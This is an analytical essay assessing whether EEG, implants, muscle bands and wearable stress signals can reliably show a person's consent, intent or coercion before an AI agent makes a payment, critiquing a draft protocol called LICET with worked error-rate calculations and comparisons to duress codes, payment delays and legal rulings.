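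These results support treating an error signal as a sign that something has gone wrong, but not treating its absence as approval. A decoder with this performance would miss three in ten errors even among people steering the arm themselves, and someone looking out of the window would produce no error signal about the payment.

Gherman and Zander (2025) tested agreement more directly in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*. They analysed EEG from 13 people chosen for their similar views on immigration, racism, gender equality and LGBTQ rights. Participants watched 16 short news clips, each followed by ten statements that appeared one word at a time. Only the last word revealed which side a statement took, as in "Women in Iran deserve more independence". Participants then pressed a button to say whether they agreed.

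The decoder could distinguish morally charged words from neutral ones with 78% accuracy and, in a separate reading task, factual errors from correct statements with 66% accuracy. But it couldn't distinguish the statements participants agreed with from those they disagreed with. It detected only that a statement mattered to the reader. A payment of 4,000 euros would presumably matter to the wearer whether or not they wanted to make it, so this decoder wouldn't show the agent whether they did.

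### Satisfaction with pictures and answers

Decoders of satisfaction have been more accurate. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed ten healthy people 130 computer-generated images each, along with the text each image was supposed to match. Participants pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied, then rated the same image again. The best decoder matched their answers 80.68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

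Two choices by the researchers made the decoder's task easier. They excluded images that a participant had rated inconsistently, reasoning that ambivalence doesn't produce a clear signal. They also used the EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press, when the participant was about to answer an explicit question. The study therefore didn't test the case of a wearer who has mixed feelings about the builder and hasn't been asked a question.

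Zhang and colleagues then used the decoder to control an image generator. If the decoder estimated at least a 50% chance that the person was satisfied, the system kept the image. Otherwise, a language model compared the image with the original text and rewrote the instructions, and the generator tried again, up to five times. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the generator, the share of images that people called satisfactory rose from 64.76% to 92.38%. With an older open model, Stable Diffusion XL, it rose from 3.33% to 27.62%.

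But the researchers made the comparison only with the first image. A language model that checks for and corrects defects would probably improve many images without any brain signal. To measure what the EEG contributed, the researchers would have needed a version that rewrote the instructions just as often but at random. The decoder's output indicated only whether to continue, not what was wrong with an image. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the signal as a "high-reliability confirmation channel" for people with severe motor impairments, none of whom took part. They also write that such systems should "augment, rather than replace, deliberate human decision-making".

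*Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs* (Park, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with text. Thirty people read 50 chatbot answers each, for 12 seconds at a time, and rated them from 1 to 5. The decoder separated "very satisfied" from "very dissatisfied" with 81% accuracy. That test used 796 of the 1,500 readings, leaving out all the milder ratings, and trained and tested the decoder on the same people. Park and colleagues present the figure as evidence that the method is feasible, not as an estimate of its accuracy in real use.

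Even a perfect version of either decoder would measure how much a person likes something rather than what they intend to do. People often intend to pay a tax bill they are very unhappy about, and they may be delighted by a holiday offer they know they can't afford.

### Why robots can learn from a poor signal

Brain signals have been more useful for training machines. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) describes training a simulated robotic arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. At each step, the arm received a reward of 1 minus the estimated probability of an error-related potential, combined with rewards and penalties from the task. The decoder that estimated this probability was 70% to 90% accurate for most people.

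With the brain signal, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts by the last third of training. It succeeded in 54% when the researchers designed detailed rewards by hand, and never when it received only a reward for finishing and penalties for collisions. So the brain signal helped, but nobody was watching this arm. During training, the researchers replayed EEG recordings from 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment.

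*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines infrared light through the forehead to track changes in blood flow in the front of the brain. The study recorded 25 people as they watched or controlled programs that played two computer games and moved a simulated robot. The decoder's average F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of actual cases it finds, was 67% for telling good play from poor play and 46% for distinguishing three levels of play.

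The labels again described the machine's behavior. In the watching tasks, the researchers made the program play badly from a random moment and labelled everything after that as poor play, whatever the viewer thought. The signal also lagged 5 to 7 seconds behind events, and the researchers hadn't yet used it to train a program.

Training tolerates noise because the machine receives so many signals. If 101 readings were each right 65% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 99.9% of the time. But a wearer reacts to the builder's payment only once, so measuring that reaction 101 times would mostly repeat the same error.

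### What 65% accuracy would do to payments

Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 actions, and the wearer wants 1,900 of them but not the other 100 (5%). A decoder is right 65% of the time for both wanted and unwanted actions, which is close to the two calibration results for "agreement". The agent carries out an action if the decoder detects agreement and blocks it otherwise.

| | Carried out | Blocked |
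|---|---|---|
| Wanted actions | 1,235 | 665 |
| Unwanted actions | 35 | 65 |

Of the 1,270 actions that go ahead, 35 are unwanted, or about 2.8%. The decoder has nearly halved the share of unwanted actions, but it also blocks 35% of the wanted ones. The wearer wanted more than nine in ten of the blocked actions.

The agent could ask the wearer to approve or reject each of the 730 blocked actions. It would then ask 1,270 fewer questions than if it asked about every action, and 35 unwanted actions would go through, compared with about 64 if it picked 730 actions to ask about at random. A spending limit might work as well, and the wearer could read and change it.

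The decoder registers agreement for 65% of wanted actions and 35% of unwanted ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Screen taps had a ratio of 2.3 in Yan's experiment, but only about 1.02 among Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts. On these figures, the decoder would provide somewhat weaker evidence of intent than the taps in Yan's experiment, but better evidence than a tap from someone worn down by prompts.

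That assumes the laboratory accuracy carries over to payments, and it hasn't yet carried over from cursor tasks to conversations. At the 81% accuracy the satisfaction decoders reached, 1.2% of the actions carried out would be unwanted, and the agent would block 19% of the wanted ones. If people reacted to invoices as distinctly as they do to answers they love or hate, this would be a real improvement.

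### Acting before the person has finished deciding

A designer might look for intention in the brain activity that precedes an action instead of the reaction that follows it. The best-known signal of this kind is the readiness potential, a slow change in the EEG over the motor areas that can begin more than a second before a voluntary movement. The physiologist Benjamin Libet found that it starts several hundred milliseconds before the moment when people say they decided to move. If the movement is already determined when the signal starts, an agent could save time by acting on the signal.

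In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues published an experiment in the journal *PNAS* that tested whether people can still cancel a movement at that stage. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review by members of the same team, describes it as a duel between a person and a computer. Ten people each faced a button on the floor and a light on a screen. They won a point by pressing the button with a foot while the light was green, and lost one by pressing after it turned red.

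At first the computer turned the light red at random. The researchers trained a decoder on the EEG from this stage, and the computer then turned the light red whenever the decoder predicted that the person was about to move. A sensor on the calf recorded when the muscle started working.

People won about two-thirds of the random trials, but only about one-third once the computer could use the decoder on their brain activity. In roughly 20% of trials with the decoder, they pressed the button too late, and in about 15% they started to move but stopped themselves. In the remaining third or so, they didn't visibly move. Some of these were probably false alarms, but a second brain signal of movement preparation suggested that in others the person had been about to move and cancelled.

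When the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, people rarely moved. When it turned red later, they couldn't help starting to move, although they could sometimes stop before reaching the button. *Probing for Intentions* cites another experiment, by Matsuhashi and Hallett, that put this point of no return at about 130 milliseconds before the action. By either estimate, people could still change their minds for most of the time their brains were preparing to move.

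An agent that paid the builder as soon as it detected a readiness potential would act about a second sooner, but the person could no longer back out. Normally, someone who decides against pressing "approve" at the last moment has approved nothing, and nobody else finds out. Here, the agent would already have sent the money. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* warns that "no critical actions should be triggered in this way", because the extra speed takes away people's opportunity to reconsider.

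The readiness potential may not appear before the decisions that matter most. Choosing when to press a button in a game is arbitrary, and *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments that seem to find no readiness potential before more deliberate choices. Even when the signal does appear, an agent can't tell from it what the movement is for, since someone would prepare to press "refuse" in much the same way as "approve". Many intentions also have no movement attached to them yet. A wearer who decides on Monday to pay the builder on Friday if the tiles are up by then intends to pay but isn't about to do anything.

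### Words that nobody has said aloud

Implanted electrodes pick up far more detail than sensors on the scalp. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) recorded from the motor cortex of four people who had lost most or all of their speech to a stroke or to the nerve disease ALS. The researchers wanted to know whether they could decode sentences the participants only imagined saying, which is less tiring than trying to speak.

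They could do so in real time, but with many mistakes. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the system got between 14% and 33% of words wrong, depending on the participant. With 125,000 words, it got between 26% and 54% wrong. Results vary greatly between people. *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, which used implants in another part of the brain and a choice of eight words, reports 79% accuracy for one participant and 23% for the other.

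Kunz and colleagues also checked whether they could decode thoughts that participants hadn't meant to share. They asked two people to count coloured shapes on a screen, without telling them to say the numbers in their heads. A decoder restricted to number words produced numbers that tended to rise during the count, so it was probably detecting silent counting. When participants thought freely, for example about a favourite food, the decoded sentences were mostly gibberish.

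The same brain areas responded to words that participants heard or read silently, with patterns similar to those for imagined speech. A wearer who silently reads "approve the payment" on a screen might therefore produce a signal that resembles saying it. This could recreate the Midas touch problem of eye tracking, in which a system mistakes looking at something for choosing it.

The researchers tried two ways to keep private speech private. One trained a decoder to treat imagined speech as silence. This method relied on the "motor-intent" dimension, their term for a difference in brain activity between trying to speak and only imagining it. It worked on recorded data, but they haven't yet tested it live.

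The other was an imagined keyword, which the system had to detect before it began decoding inner speech. In live tests with one participant, it correctly identified whether the keyword was present 98.75% of the time. That figure and its margin of error match 79 correct results out of 80, so the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

The keyword makes the signal deliberate, even though the system could have read it continuously. It separates "I suppose I should pay him", which the wearer might think at any time, from an instruction to the agent. But the system could still misread the instruction. If it got each word wrong 26% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all four words of "don't pay him yet" right only about 30% of the time, and losing the first or last word would change the meaning. The agent would still have to display what it had understood and wait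 for the wearer to confirm it.

### Muscles that answer a question

A muscle-sensing wristband avoids much of this difficulty because it reads a movement the wearer makes on purpose. The muscles that move the fingers lie mostly in the forearm, and their electrical activity differs between gestures. *A Wireless, High-Quality, Soft and Portable Wrist-Worn System for sEMG Signal Detection* describes a soft four-sensor band that recognised four gestures with more than 95% accuracy.

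If a pinch means yes and a fist means no, the wearer can read the builder's details and then answer either way. The designer doesn't need a theory of how the body shows that someone wants something, because the wearer has learned what the gestures mean. A misread gesture is also easier to correct, because the band can vibrate to show which answer it received and the wearer can make the gesture again.

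Accuracy in telling four gestures apart doesn't show how often someone will make one by accident while cooking or carrying shopping. Products have also fallen short of laboratory results. *Big data in myoelectric control* describes the Myo Armband, a cheap device released in 2014 with five built-in gestures, including a double tap. Users could calibrate it with a single example of each gesture, but many found that the recognition didn't work well. A payment system could reduce accidental approvals by using a gesture that people rarely make otherwise and accepting it only for a few seconds after showing a request.

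Muscle signals can also help people who can barely move. *MyoGestic* presents a bracelet with 32 sensors for people who have lost hand function through nervous system damage. The wearer watches a hand on a screen and attempts the same movement. The software decodes whatever muscle activity remains and shows the result on a second on-screen hand, so the wearer can see which movement it decoded.

### Where implicit signals have the strongest case

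The argument from access is strongest for people who can't move or speak, but for many of them the most promising technology relies on deliberate signals. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* follows a man with ALS who also took part in the inner-speech study. His implant lets him speak through a computer, and he moves a cursor and clicks by imagining movements. After gaining cursor control, he used it for an average of about two hours a day. In tests the cursor conveyed 2.9 bits per second, and a choice between yes and no needs only one bit. He can therefore approve or refuse a payment himself, so an agent has no reason to guess from his passive reactions. Even some patients who seem unresponsive have answered yes-or-no questions by imagining different activities on request.

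*Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 15 to 30% of users never gain reliable control of a brain-computer interface, even after extensive training. It calls for agents to become active partners that infer what users intend from their brain activity. For someone who has no other way to communicate, a rough indication of discomfort or interest may be far better than nothing, and an agent could use it to decide what to offer next or when to ask again.

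A passive brain signal would be a poor basis for spending a person's money. *Visualization and workload with implicit fNIRS-based BCI* compares a passive interface to a screen that adjusts its brightness to the light in the room. Automatic adjustment suits brightness because the user can change it back, but a person who can't speak or move may be unable to report that an agent guessed wrong. Chen and colleagues recommend that agents express their uncertainty and ask for clarification when a signal is ambiguous, but this also requires the user to have some way to answer.

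Implicit signals do best when they correct a choice the person has already made. Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder (2012), in *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters*, studied a system that lets people spell by directing their attention to letters. The system rejected a letter it had picked if the user's brain then produced an error signal. Across 11 people, it detected these signals with an average accuracy of 89.1%, and spelling became 49% faster. People who made the most spelling errors without this correction gained the most.

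In that system, the user deliberately chose a letter, the computer had the exact time at which it displayed its guess, and a false alarm only meant spelling a letter again. An agent could similarly use error signals to pause before an action or flag one for review, where a mistaken pause usually does little harm. If it treated a missing error signal as permission to pay, each error it failed to detect could cost the wearer 4,000 euros.

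## Whether body signals reveal coercion

Someone who pays under threat knows about the payment and intends to make it, but is not free to refuse. A wearer held at knifepoint has decided to give up 4,000 euros to save their life, so even a perfect decoder of intentions would report that they intend to pay. LICET looks for signs of coercion in how far the wearer's readings are from their calm baseline.

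### Coercion, fear and incapacity

Coercion is the use of force or threats to make someone do something they would otherwise refuse. It depends on what another person has done, which a sensor on the victim's wrist can't measure. The sensor can at most detect the victim's fear, and fear has many causes other than coercion. The table compares coercion with other conditions that a designer might confuse with it.

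| Condition | Example | Is the wearer free and able to decide? | What the body may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A man at the door threatens the wearer unless the money goes out | Not free | Alarm, or very little |
| Stress | The wearer has an exam tomorrow | Yes | Alarm |
| Haste | The builder goes on holiday in an hour | Usually | Mild arousal |
| Fear of the outcome | The roof may fall in unless work starts today | Yes | Alarm |
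| Intoxication | The wearer has drunk a bottle of wine | Free, but perhaps not able | Depends on the substance and dose |
| Incapacity | The wearer has dementia and can't understand the bill | Not able | Often nothing unusual |

A wearer whose roof is about to collapse may approve a payment for repairs with a racing pulse and shaking hands. The decision is still theirs, and if an agent refused to pay because they were frightened, they could lose the house.

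A victim of coercion can be calm. A woman whose partner has controlled her wages for years may send him the money every payday with no change in her pulse, because she long ago stopped believing she could refuse. A blackmailer who sets a deadline a week away gives the victim time to calm down before paying.

### How LICET measures distance from calm

LICET's first version refused a request if the wearer's heart rate was above 100 beats a minute and their heart rate variability, a measure of how much the time between beats changes, was below 35 milliseconds. Someone who had just run for a bus might meet both conditions. Pereira acknowledged that the rule could wrongly flag people with naturally fast hearts and miss coercion in highly trained people.

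The current version compares wearers with themselves. Its third layer, which follows the ECG and skin conductance checks, combines five signals:

- heart rate variability
- the general level of skin conductance
- the number of brief rises in skin conductance per minute
- skin temperature compared with rest
- the strength of the small natural tremor in the muscles, at 8 to 12 cycles a second.

The server converts each signal to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the wearer's own baseline. It then combines the five scores into a Mahalanobis distance:

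D = √((z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the list of five scores, μ is their average when the wearer is calm, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each score varies and which scores tend to vary together. The formula in effect divides by S, which keeps the server from counting related changes twice. If two signals normally rise together, a rise in both adds less to the distance than a rise in one and a fall in the other.

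Pereira recommends refusing any request made when the wearer's signals are at a distance of more than 2.5 from baseline. When the signals are unrelated, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. A wearer who is 1.2 standard deviations from baseline on all five signals has a distance of √(5 × 1.2²), or about 2.7, so the server refuses the request even though no single reading is remarkable. A wearer who is 2.4 standard deviations from baseline on one signal and at baseline on the other four has a distance of 2.4, so the server accepts the request.

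Squaring also removes the direction of each change. A wearer who is much more relaxed than usual can be as far from baseline as one who is terrified. The distance measures how unusual a reading is, so the server has to treat unusual readings as coercion.

If the five signals are jointly normal, a genuine, calm wearer exceeds the threshold of 2.5 about 28% of the time. The squared distance then follows a chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom, and the cut-off is 2.5² = 6.25. A single normally distributed signal is more than 2.5 standard deviations from its average only about 1% of the time, but five signals have more ways to be unusual. To refuse only 1% of calm readings, Pereira would have to raise the threshold to about 3.9, which would let more frightened people through.

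Even the 28% refusal rate depends on wearers being in the same condition as when they recorded their baseline. Under the draft, wearers are to sit calmly for those recordings, with no exercise in the previous half hour and no stimulants in the previous two hours. Someone who approves a payment after a coffee or a walk upstairs doesn't meet those conditions, so the real refusal rate would probably be higher.

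### Five sessions are too few

The draft requires at least five baseline sessions of three minutes or more, spread over at least three days, and specifies a covariance matrix computed across sessions. With only five sessions, the server can't calculate the distance.

The reason is easiest to see with two signals and two sessions. On a graph of one signal against the other, the sessions are two points, which always lie on a line. They don't vary at right angles to that line, so a formula that divides by the variation in every direction would divide by zero. In the same way, five sessions can vary in at most four independent directions. With five signals, there is always a direction in which the data don't vary, so the matrix has no inverse.

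A programmer could work around this, for instance by adding a small number to each signal's variance. But the size of that number would affect which wearers the server refused, and the draft doesn't specify it.

A few more sessions make the calculation possible but not reliable. If the signals are again assumed to be normally distributed, the standard formula for distances estimated from small samples implies that the server would refuse about 69% of genuine calm readings with a baseline of ten sessions, and about 41% with 30. Because a baseline expires after 30 days, collecting 30 sessions would mean recording one every day.

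More recordings wouldn't help someone who lives under coercion. The draft relies on wearers to report that they were calm, and a controlling partner could sit beside the wearer at every session. The server would then use the victim's ordinary state, recorded under coercion, as its standard for free choice.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Pereira defends this layer on the grounds that it makes an attack harder. An attacker who wanted to hide a victim's fear with drugs would have to keep five signals normal at once, and a witness or doctor would be more likely to notice something. The draft also includes rules for refusing a request if the readings resemble the effects of beta-blockers, anticholinergics or opioids. Pereira asserts that no known combination of drugs could hide fear from all five signals and leave the victim able to think, but reports no experiment that tested this.

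This argument about cost applies mainly to attackers who use drugs. The five signals aren't independent, because two come from skin conductance and all five respond at least partly to the same nervous system. If the victim calms down, all five can return towards baseline together. An attacker might cause this by waiting an hour, or by making the threat the day before.

The drug rules also create a problem for the many patients who take these medicines on prescription. If a patient starts a course after recording a baseline, their agent might no longer be able to pay for anything.

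The server's reply to the agent still includes a coercion risk rating of low, medium or high. The first version defined those levels by heart rate and heart rate variability. The current draft drops that rule without replacing it, so two servers could follow the draft and give the same wearer different ratings.

### A horror film and a false accusation

Gupta and Gao's *Fighting Coercion Attacks in Key Generation using Skin Conductance* (2010) proposed a stronger defence than an alarm. Their system generates a cryptographic key from both the user's spoken password and their skin conductance. A frightened user would produce the wrong key and couldn't open the vault even to save themselves, so an attacker who knew this would have no reason to threaten them. Gupta and Gao acknowledge that the design could endanger users if attackers didn't know how it worked, and that an attacker might accuse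 a victim of deliberately mispronouncing the password.

They couldn't ethically threaten anyone, so they frightened volunteers in two other ways. The first experiment compared people looking at pleasant pictures with the same people watching a horror film while a fake heartbeat sped up. The second went as follows:

1. The researchers told the participant never to press the ALT key, because it would crash the computer and destroy all the data.
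2. They left the participant alone to type sentences.
3. After three minutes the computer restarted by itself and displayed error messages.
4. A researcher came in, examined the computer and accused the participant of pressing the key.

Some participants apologised repeatedly, and some confessed to pressing it. Thirty-nine people completed the study, and four others pulled off the sensors when they became nervous.

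At one setting in the second experiment, the system wrongly rejected 2.2% of calm samples and wrongly accepted 3.2% of stressed ones using skin conductance alone. The horror film gave noticeably worse results, probably because some scenes weren't frightening enough. With voice included, the system generated a key in 6 to 15% of cases where it shouldn't have, and in up to 22% at looser settings.

This is good evidence that skin conductance can distinguish calm from alarm within one sitting. It is much weaker evidence that it can detect coercion, because nobody forced the participants to approve anything. They feared being blamed for an accident, which is common and leaves a person free to make decisions. A system that rejects consent when it detects coercion should have accepted theirs.

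The set-up also favoured the detector. Calm recordings always came before stressed ones, so a gradual drift in the readings could account for some of the difference between them. The room was quiet and temperature-controlled, and no participant was recorded again on another day. Gupta and Gao didn't test happy, sad or angry users, and expected the system to reject more genuine users in those states. They left the effect of sedatives to later work.

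A follow-up by Gupta, Ding and Gao, *Coercion Resistance in Authentication Responsibility Shifting*, studied people who help others back into a locked account. It found that coercing these helpers to assist in an attack made their skin conductance fluctuate involuntarily. This is closer to the case a bank cares about, but such fluctuations are useful to a bank only if they are rare without coercion.

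### What smartwatches call stress

Large studies of daily life show that the problem is much harder outside a quiet room. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data in a Large Student Sample*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 781 students in the Netherlands who wore a Garmin watch for about three months. The students were prompted four times a day to rate their stress from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared each rating with the watch's own stress score, which runs from 0 to 100.

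The watch's score was only weakly related to students' reported stress. When a student's reported stress rose by one standard deviation, the score rose by 0.026 standard deviations. Going from the lowest stress rating to the highest went with a rise of about 3 points in the watch's score, while the difference between morning and midday was about 19 points. A substantial number of students had lower scores when they felt more stressed.

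The watch did better on other measures. Its estimate of sleep duration was clearly related to how well students said they had slept (standardised association 0.26). So the weak result for stress doesn't mean the students answered carelessly or the watch recorded nothing useful.

The measurements may be part of the problem. Garmin doesn't publish its formula, and a single question is a crude measure of stress. Siepe and colleagues also point out that the body's arousal doesn't show whether a feeling is pleasant. *Are you stressed or just excited*, a study of 95 students over 28 days, found that the Garmin score was higher when students felt moderate or intense positive emotions and lower when they felt calm or relaxed, but had no association with intense negative emotions. A coercion detector based on this score might flag a wearer who was excited about a new kitchen and miss one who was terrified.

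Other findings are more favourable. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) concludes that the Garmin score does indicate mental stress, but that heart rate alone indicates it better. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of studies of college students, describes another comparison in which heart rate tracked reported stress best and the Garmin score added little. However, heart rate isn't one of the five signals in LICET's distance.

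None of these studies tests LICET directly. Garmin derives its stress score from heart rate variability, and LICET's extra signals, such as skin conductance and tremor, might help. But refusing payments on that basis requires evidence from ordinary days, and Pereira's draft reports none. One of the researchers behind the Garmin study told Leiden University (2025) that the stress data "is clearly not an objective measure of what we perceive as stress". Even an accurate measure of stress would not by itself show coercion, since a person can feel stressed without any threat.

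### No fingerprint for fear

Better sensors would solve the problem only if fear, or coercion, had its own pattern in the body. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether emotions do. The classical view is that each emotion has a characteristic pattern of heart rate, breathing, sweating and other responses. The rival view is that the body prepares for whatever the situation demands, so an angry person who shouts shows a different pattern from one who freezes.

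Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations*, combined 202 laboratory studies to test the two views. Emotions clearly affected the body, with average increases in 59.4% of the measures. But the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and the same emotion produced quite different changes across studies. How researchers provoked the emotion, such as with films or imagined scenes, explained little of this variation.

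Defenders of the classical view reply that laboratory emotions are too mild, and that distinct patterns would emerge in real life. A real robbery is more frightening than a film clip, and 202 experiments on mild emotions can't rule out a pattern that appears only in extreme fear. Such a pattern would help detect coercion in a robbery, but it would not identify coercion by a partner or a blackmailer, where the victim may feel shame, anger or very little.

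### One true case in 11,000 alarms

Because coercion is rare, even a detector far better than today's would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a system handles a million approvals, 10 of them coerced, and its detector flags 90% of the coerced approvals and 10% of the others. It would correctly flag nine approvals and wrongly flag about 100,000.

Ten of the million approvals are coerced, and the system detects nine. The other 999,990 approvals produce 99,999 false alarms. Only 9 of the 100,008 alarms are genuine, or about one in 11,000.

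The table repeats the calculation with two other pairs of error rates. The second row assumes that the skin conductance results from Gupta and Gao's accusation experiment hold for real coercion in daily life. The third row uses the 28% of calm readings that LICET's threshold would refuse with an ideal baseline. It also assumes that the threshold would detect 90% of coercion, but there is no evidence for that figure.

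| Detector | Coerced approvals detected, out of 10 | False alarms per million approvals | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative system | 9 | About 100,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Skin conductance in the accusation experiment | 9.7 | About 22,000 | 1 in 2,300 |
| LICET's distance, with an ideal baseline | 9 (assumed) | About 280,000 | 1 in 31,000 |

A customer who approved ten actions a day could expect one false alarm a day from the illustrative system and one coerced approval every 27 years. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about nine in a million for half of all alarms to be genuine.

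A bank might accept many false alarms if each were easy to handle. The simplest response is to ask the wearer to confirm, but a robber can force them to do that too. Refusing every flagged payment would stop the robber but also block about 100,000 legitimate payments, and the bank could not call the police for every alarm.

An alarm is more likely to indicate coercion if the bank checks for fear only when a transfer already looks suspicious. Suppose one in 100 large transfers made to new accounts at three in the morning is coerced. An alarm from the same detector would raise the probability of coercion from 1% to about 8%, which could justify a phone call. Most of the suspicion comes from the hour, the amount and the account, which the bank can check without measuring anyone's body.

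### Robbers, partners and blackmailers

Real coercion varies widely in how much fear a recording would show. A street robbery is the easiest kind to detect. The robber unlocks the phone by holding it up to the victim's face, and the victim sends the money under threat. The victim's heart is probably racing, and the change is sudden.

Some robbers incapacitate their victims instead. In 2025 a New York jury convicted three men of murder over robberies in which a gang drugged men outside bars, used the victims' faces to unlock their phones and emptied their accounts. A drugged victim may show no fear and, like the sleeping phone owners in the Chinese theft cases, can't make a decision.

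Control by a partner poses a different problem because it can last for years. In 2015, England and Wales made controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship a crime, and the offence covers repeated or continuous conduct rather than a single threat. The abuser doesn't need to make a new threat for each payment if the victim already knows what refusal would lead to. A system that compares each reading with the victim's usual state would find nothing unusual.

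Monitoring could also make such a victim less safe. If the agent refuses a transfer and gives unusual stress as the reason, the partner may blame the victim. A partner who can see the wearable's data through a shared account, as many can, would learn when the victim was frightened and perhaps of what.

### Thumbs under arrest

US courts have had to decide what people reveal about their minds when police compel them to unlock their phones. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from forcing people to testify against themselves. It generally doesn't prevent police from taking blood or fingerprints, because those don't disclose what a person knows.

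In *United States of America v. Jeremy Travis Payne* (Tallman, 2024), an officer took hold of Payne's thumb and pressed it to his phone to unlock it. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was not testimony. According to 9to5Mac, the judges reasoned that the unlocking "required no cognitive exertion" and would have worked even if Payne had been unconscious.

The D.C. Circuit (2025) reached the opposite result in *United States v. Brown*. An FBI agent had ordered a defendant named Schwartz to unlock his phone, and Schwartz did so with his thumb. The court held that by obeying, Schwartz had communicated that he controlled the phone and knew which finger would unlock it. It described its decision as consistent with *Payne*, where the Ninth Circuit had said the outcome might have been different if the officer had made Payne choose the finger.

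Other courts remain divided. The Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment* notes that several district courts have agreed with the Ninth Circuit. In *People v Manganiello*, Ogden wrote for a New York appeals court that a compelled biometric unlocking had violated the defendant's rights in the circumstances of that case, even though the police had a search warrant.

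These cases concern the use of evidence in criminal trials, so they don't settle when a bank may rely on a thumbprint. But *Brown* shows that a successful match reveals little about whether a person acted freely. The government first argued that Schwartz had consented to the use of his thumb, and later conceded that the agent had compelled him. The agent couldn't remember the conversation, and the match couldn't settle the dispute because the phone would have unlocked either way.

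The D.C. Circuit also reasoned that a racing heartbeat during a lie detector test is testimony, because it expresses a thought such as "I am scared to say this". By that logic, forcing a suspect to wear a wristband that infers whether they agree to something would look more like a lie detector test than a blood sample. The court wasn't considering such a device, however, and a pulse used only to help identify the suspect might not count as testimony.

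### Duress codes and delays

A duress code is a second PIN or gesture that appears to work normally but secretly warns the bank. The bank might then show a false balance, or pretend to send the payment and call the police. Gupta and Gao consider their system much stronger than duress codes, because a user who can't generate the key has nothing to surrender. But a duress code is much more accurate, since people enter it on purpose.

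If only 30% of coerced customers manage to use the code, and one uncoerced customer in a million enters it by mistake, then a million approvals with ten coerced ones would give the bank about three genuine alarms and one false one. The bank would miss more cases than it would with the illustrative body detector, but it could take every alarm seriously. The code also works for a victim who is frightened but looks calm, and anxiety about an exam doesn't trigger it.

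Duress codes can also fail. The victim has to remember the code under pressure and can't enter it while unconscious. A robber who knows that such codes exist may wait to see the money arrive, and a partner may know both the normal code and the duress code.

*Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, by Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues, proposes a login secret that users can't reveal under threat. A specially designed computer game teaches them a pattern that they can later perform without consciously knowing it. This stops an attacker from taking the secret and using it elsewhere, but it would help less against one who could force the victim to log in on the spot.

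A delay doesn't require the victim to do anything. If every large transfer to a new account waits a day and the customer can cancel it in the meantime, a robber has to hold the victim for a day or risk losing the money. Apple's Stolen Device Protection uses a similar delay. When an iPhone is away from familiar places, anyone changing the account password must pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour and pass another.

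Brazil's central bank imposed limits and delays across Pix, its instant payment service, in 2021 after kidnappers had forced victims to send money through it. The bank capped night-time transfers between individuals at 1,000 reais and made banks wait at least 24 hours before granting a request for a higher limit. This gives attackers the reason to give up that Gupta and Gao wanted to create, because victims can't raise the limit immediately, however frightened they are. The rules don't require a sensor, and customers know them in advance.

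| Measure | Against a robber | Against a controlling partner | Effect on other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body monitoring | May detect sudden fear | Likely to miss a resigned victim | Many false refusals |
| Duress code | Works if the victim remembers it and the robber is fooled | Risky if the partner knows it | Almost none |
| Delay on large payments | Forces the robber to hold the victim or risk losing the money | Little help, since the partner is still there tomorrow | Some payments arrive late |
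| Second approver | Works if that person is elsewhere | Works if that person is outside the partner's control | Someone else must be available |

An agent could combine these measures for the builder's payment, depending on the risk. It might pay small bills at once, hold the first transfer to a new account overnight, and accept a duress gesture at any time. These measures would not reliably protect someone whose partner controls the money every day. That person needs a private way to reach the bank, and perhaps an account the partner doesn't know about.

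### Emotion detection at work

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, and selling systems for that purpose, except for medical or safety reasons. The reasons given in the Act's preamble include doubts about the science, such as the limited reliability of these systems and the way emotional expression differs between people and situations.

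This could affect a company that wants a coercion check on the bookkeeper who approves its agent's payments. The Act treats physical states such as pain and fatigue differently from emotions, so a vendor might argue that its system detects unusual physiology or coercion, neither of which is an emotion. That argument is harder to make for a detector that works by looking for fear, because an unusual reading seems to be a sign of a threat only if it suggests that the bookkeeper is frightened.

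The vendor could also appeal to the safety exception, since the check might protect an employee from a violent robber. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit that exception to protecting life and health, which excludes protecting property against theft or fraud. They also exclude general monitoring of stress at work. The guidelines don't bind courts. A bank protecting its vault staff would have a better case than a firm checking invoices.

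Pereira presents LICET as a way to meet the Act's requirements for human oversight, but the draft doesn't mention the ban. Using LICET at work is also a problem because the pressure on an employee often comes from the employer. A bookkeeper whose manager insists on paying a doubtful invoice would be wearing a coercion detector that the manager's company operates.

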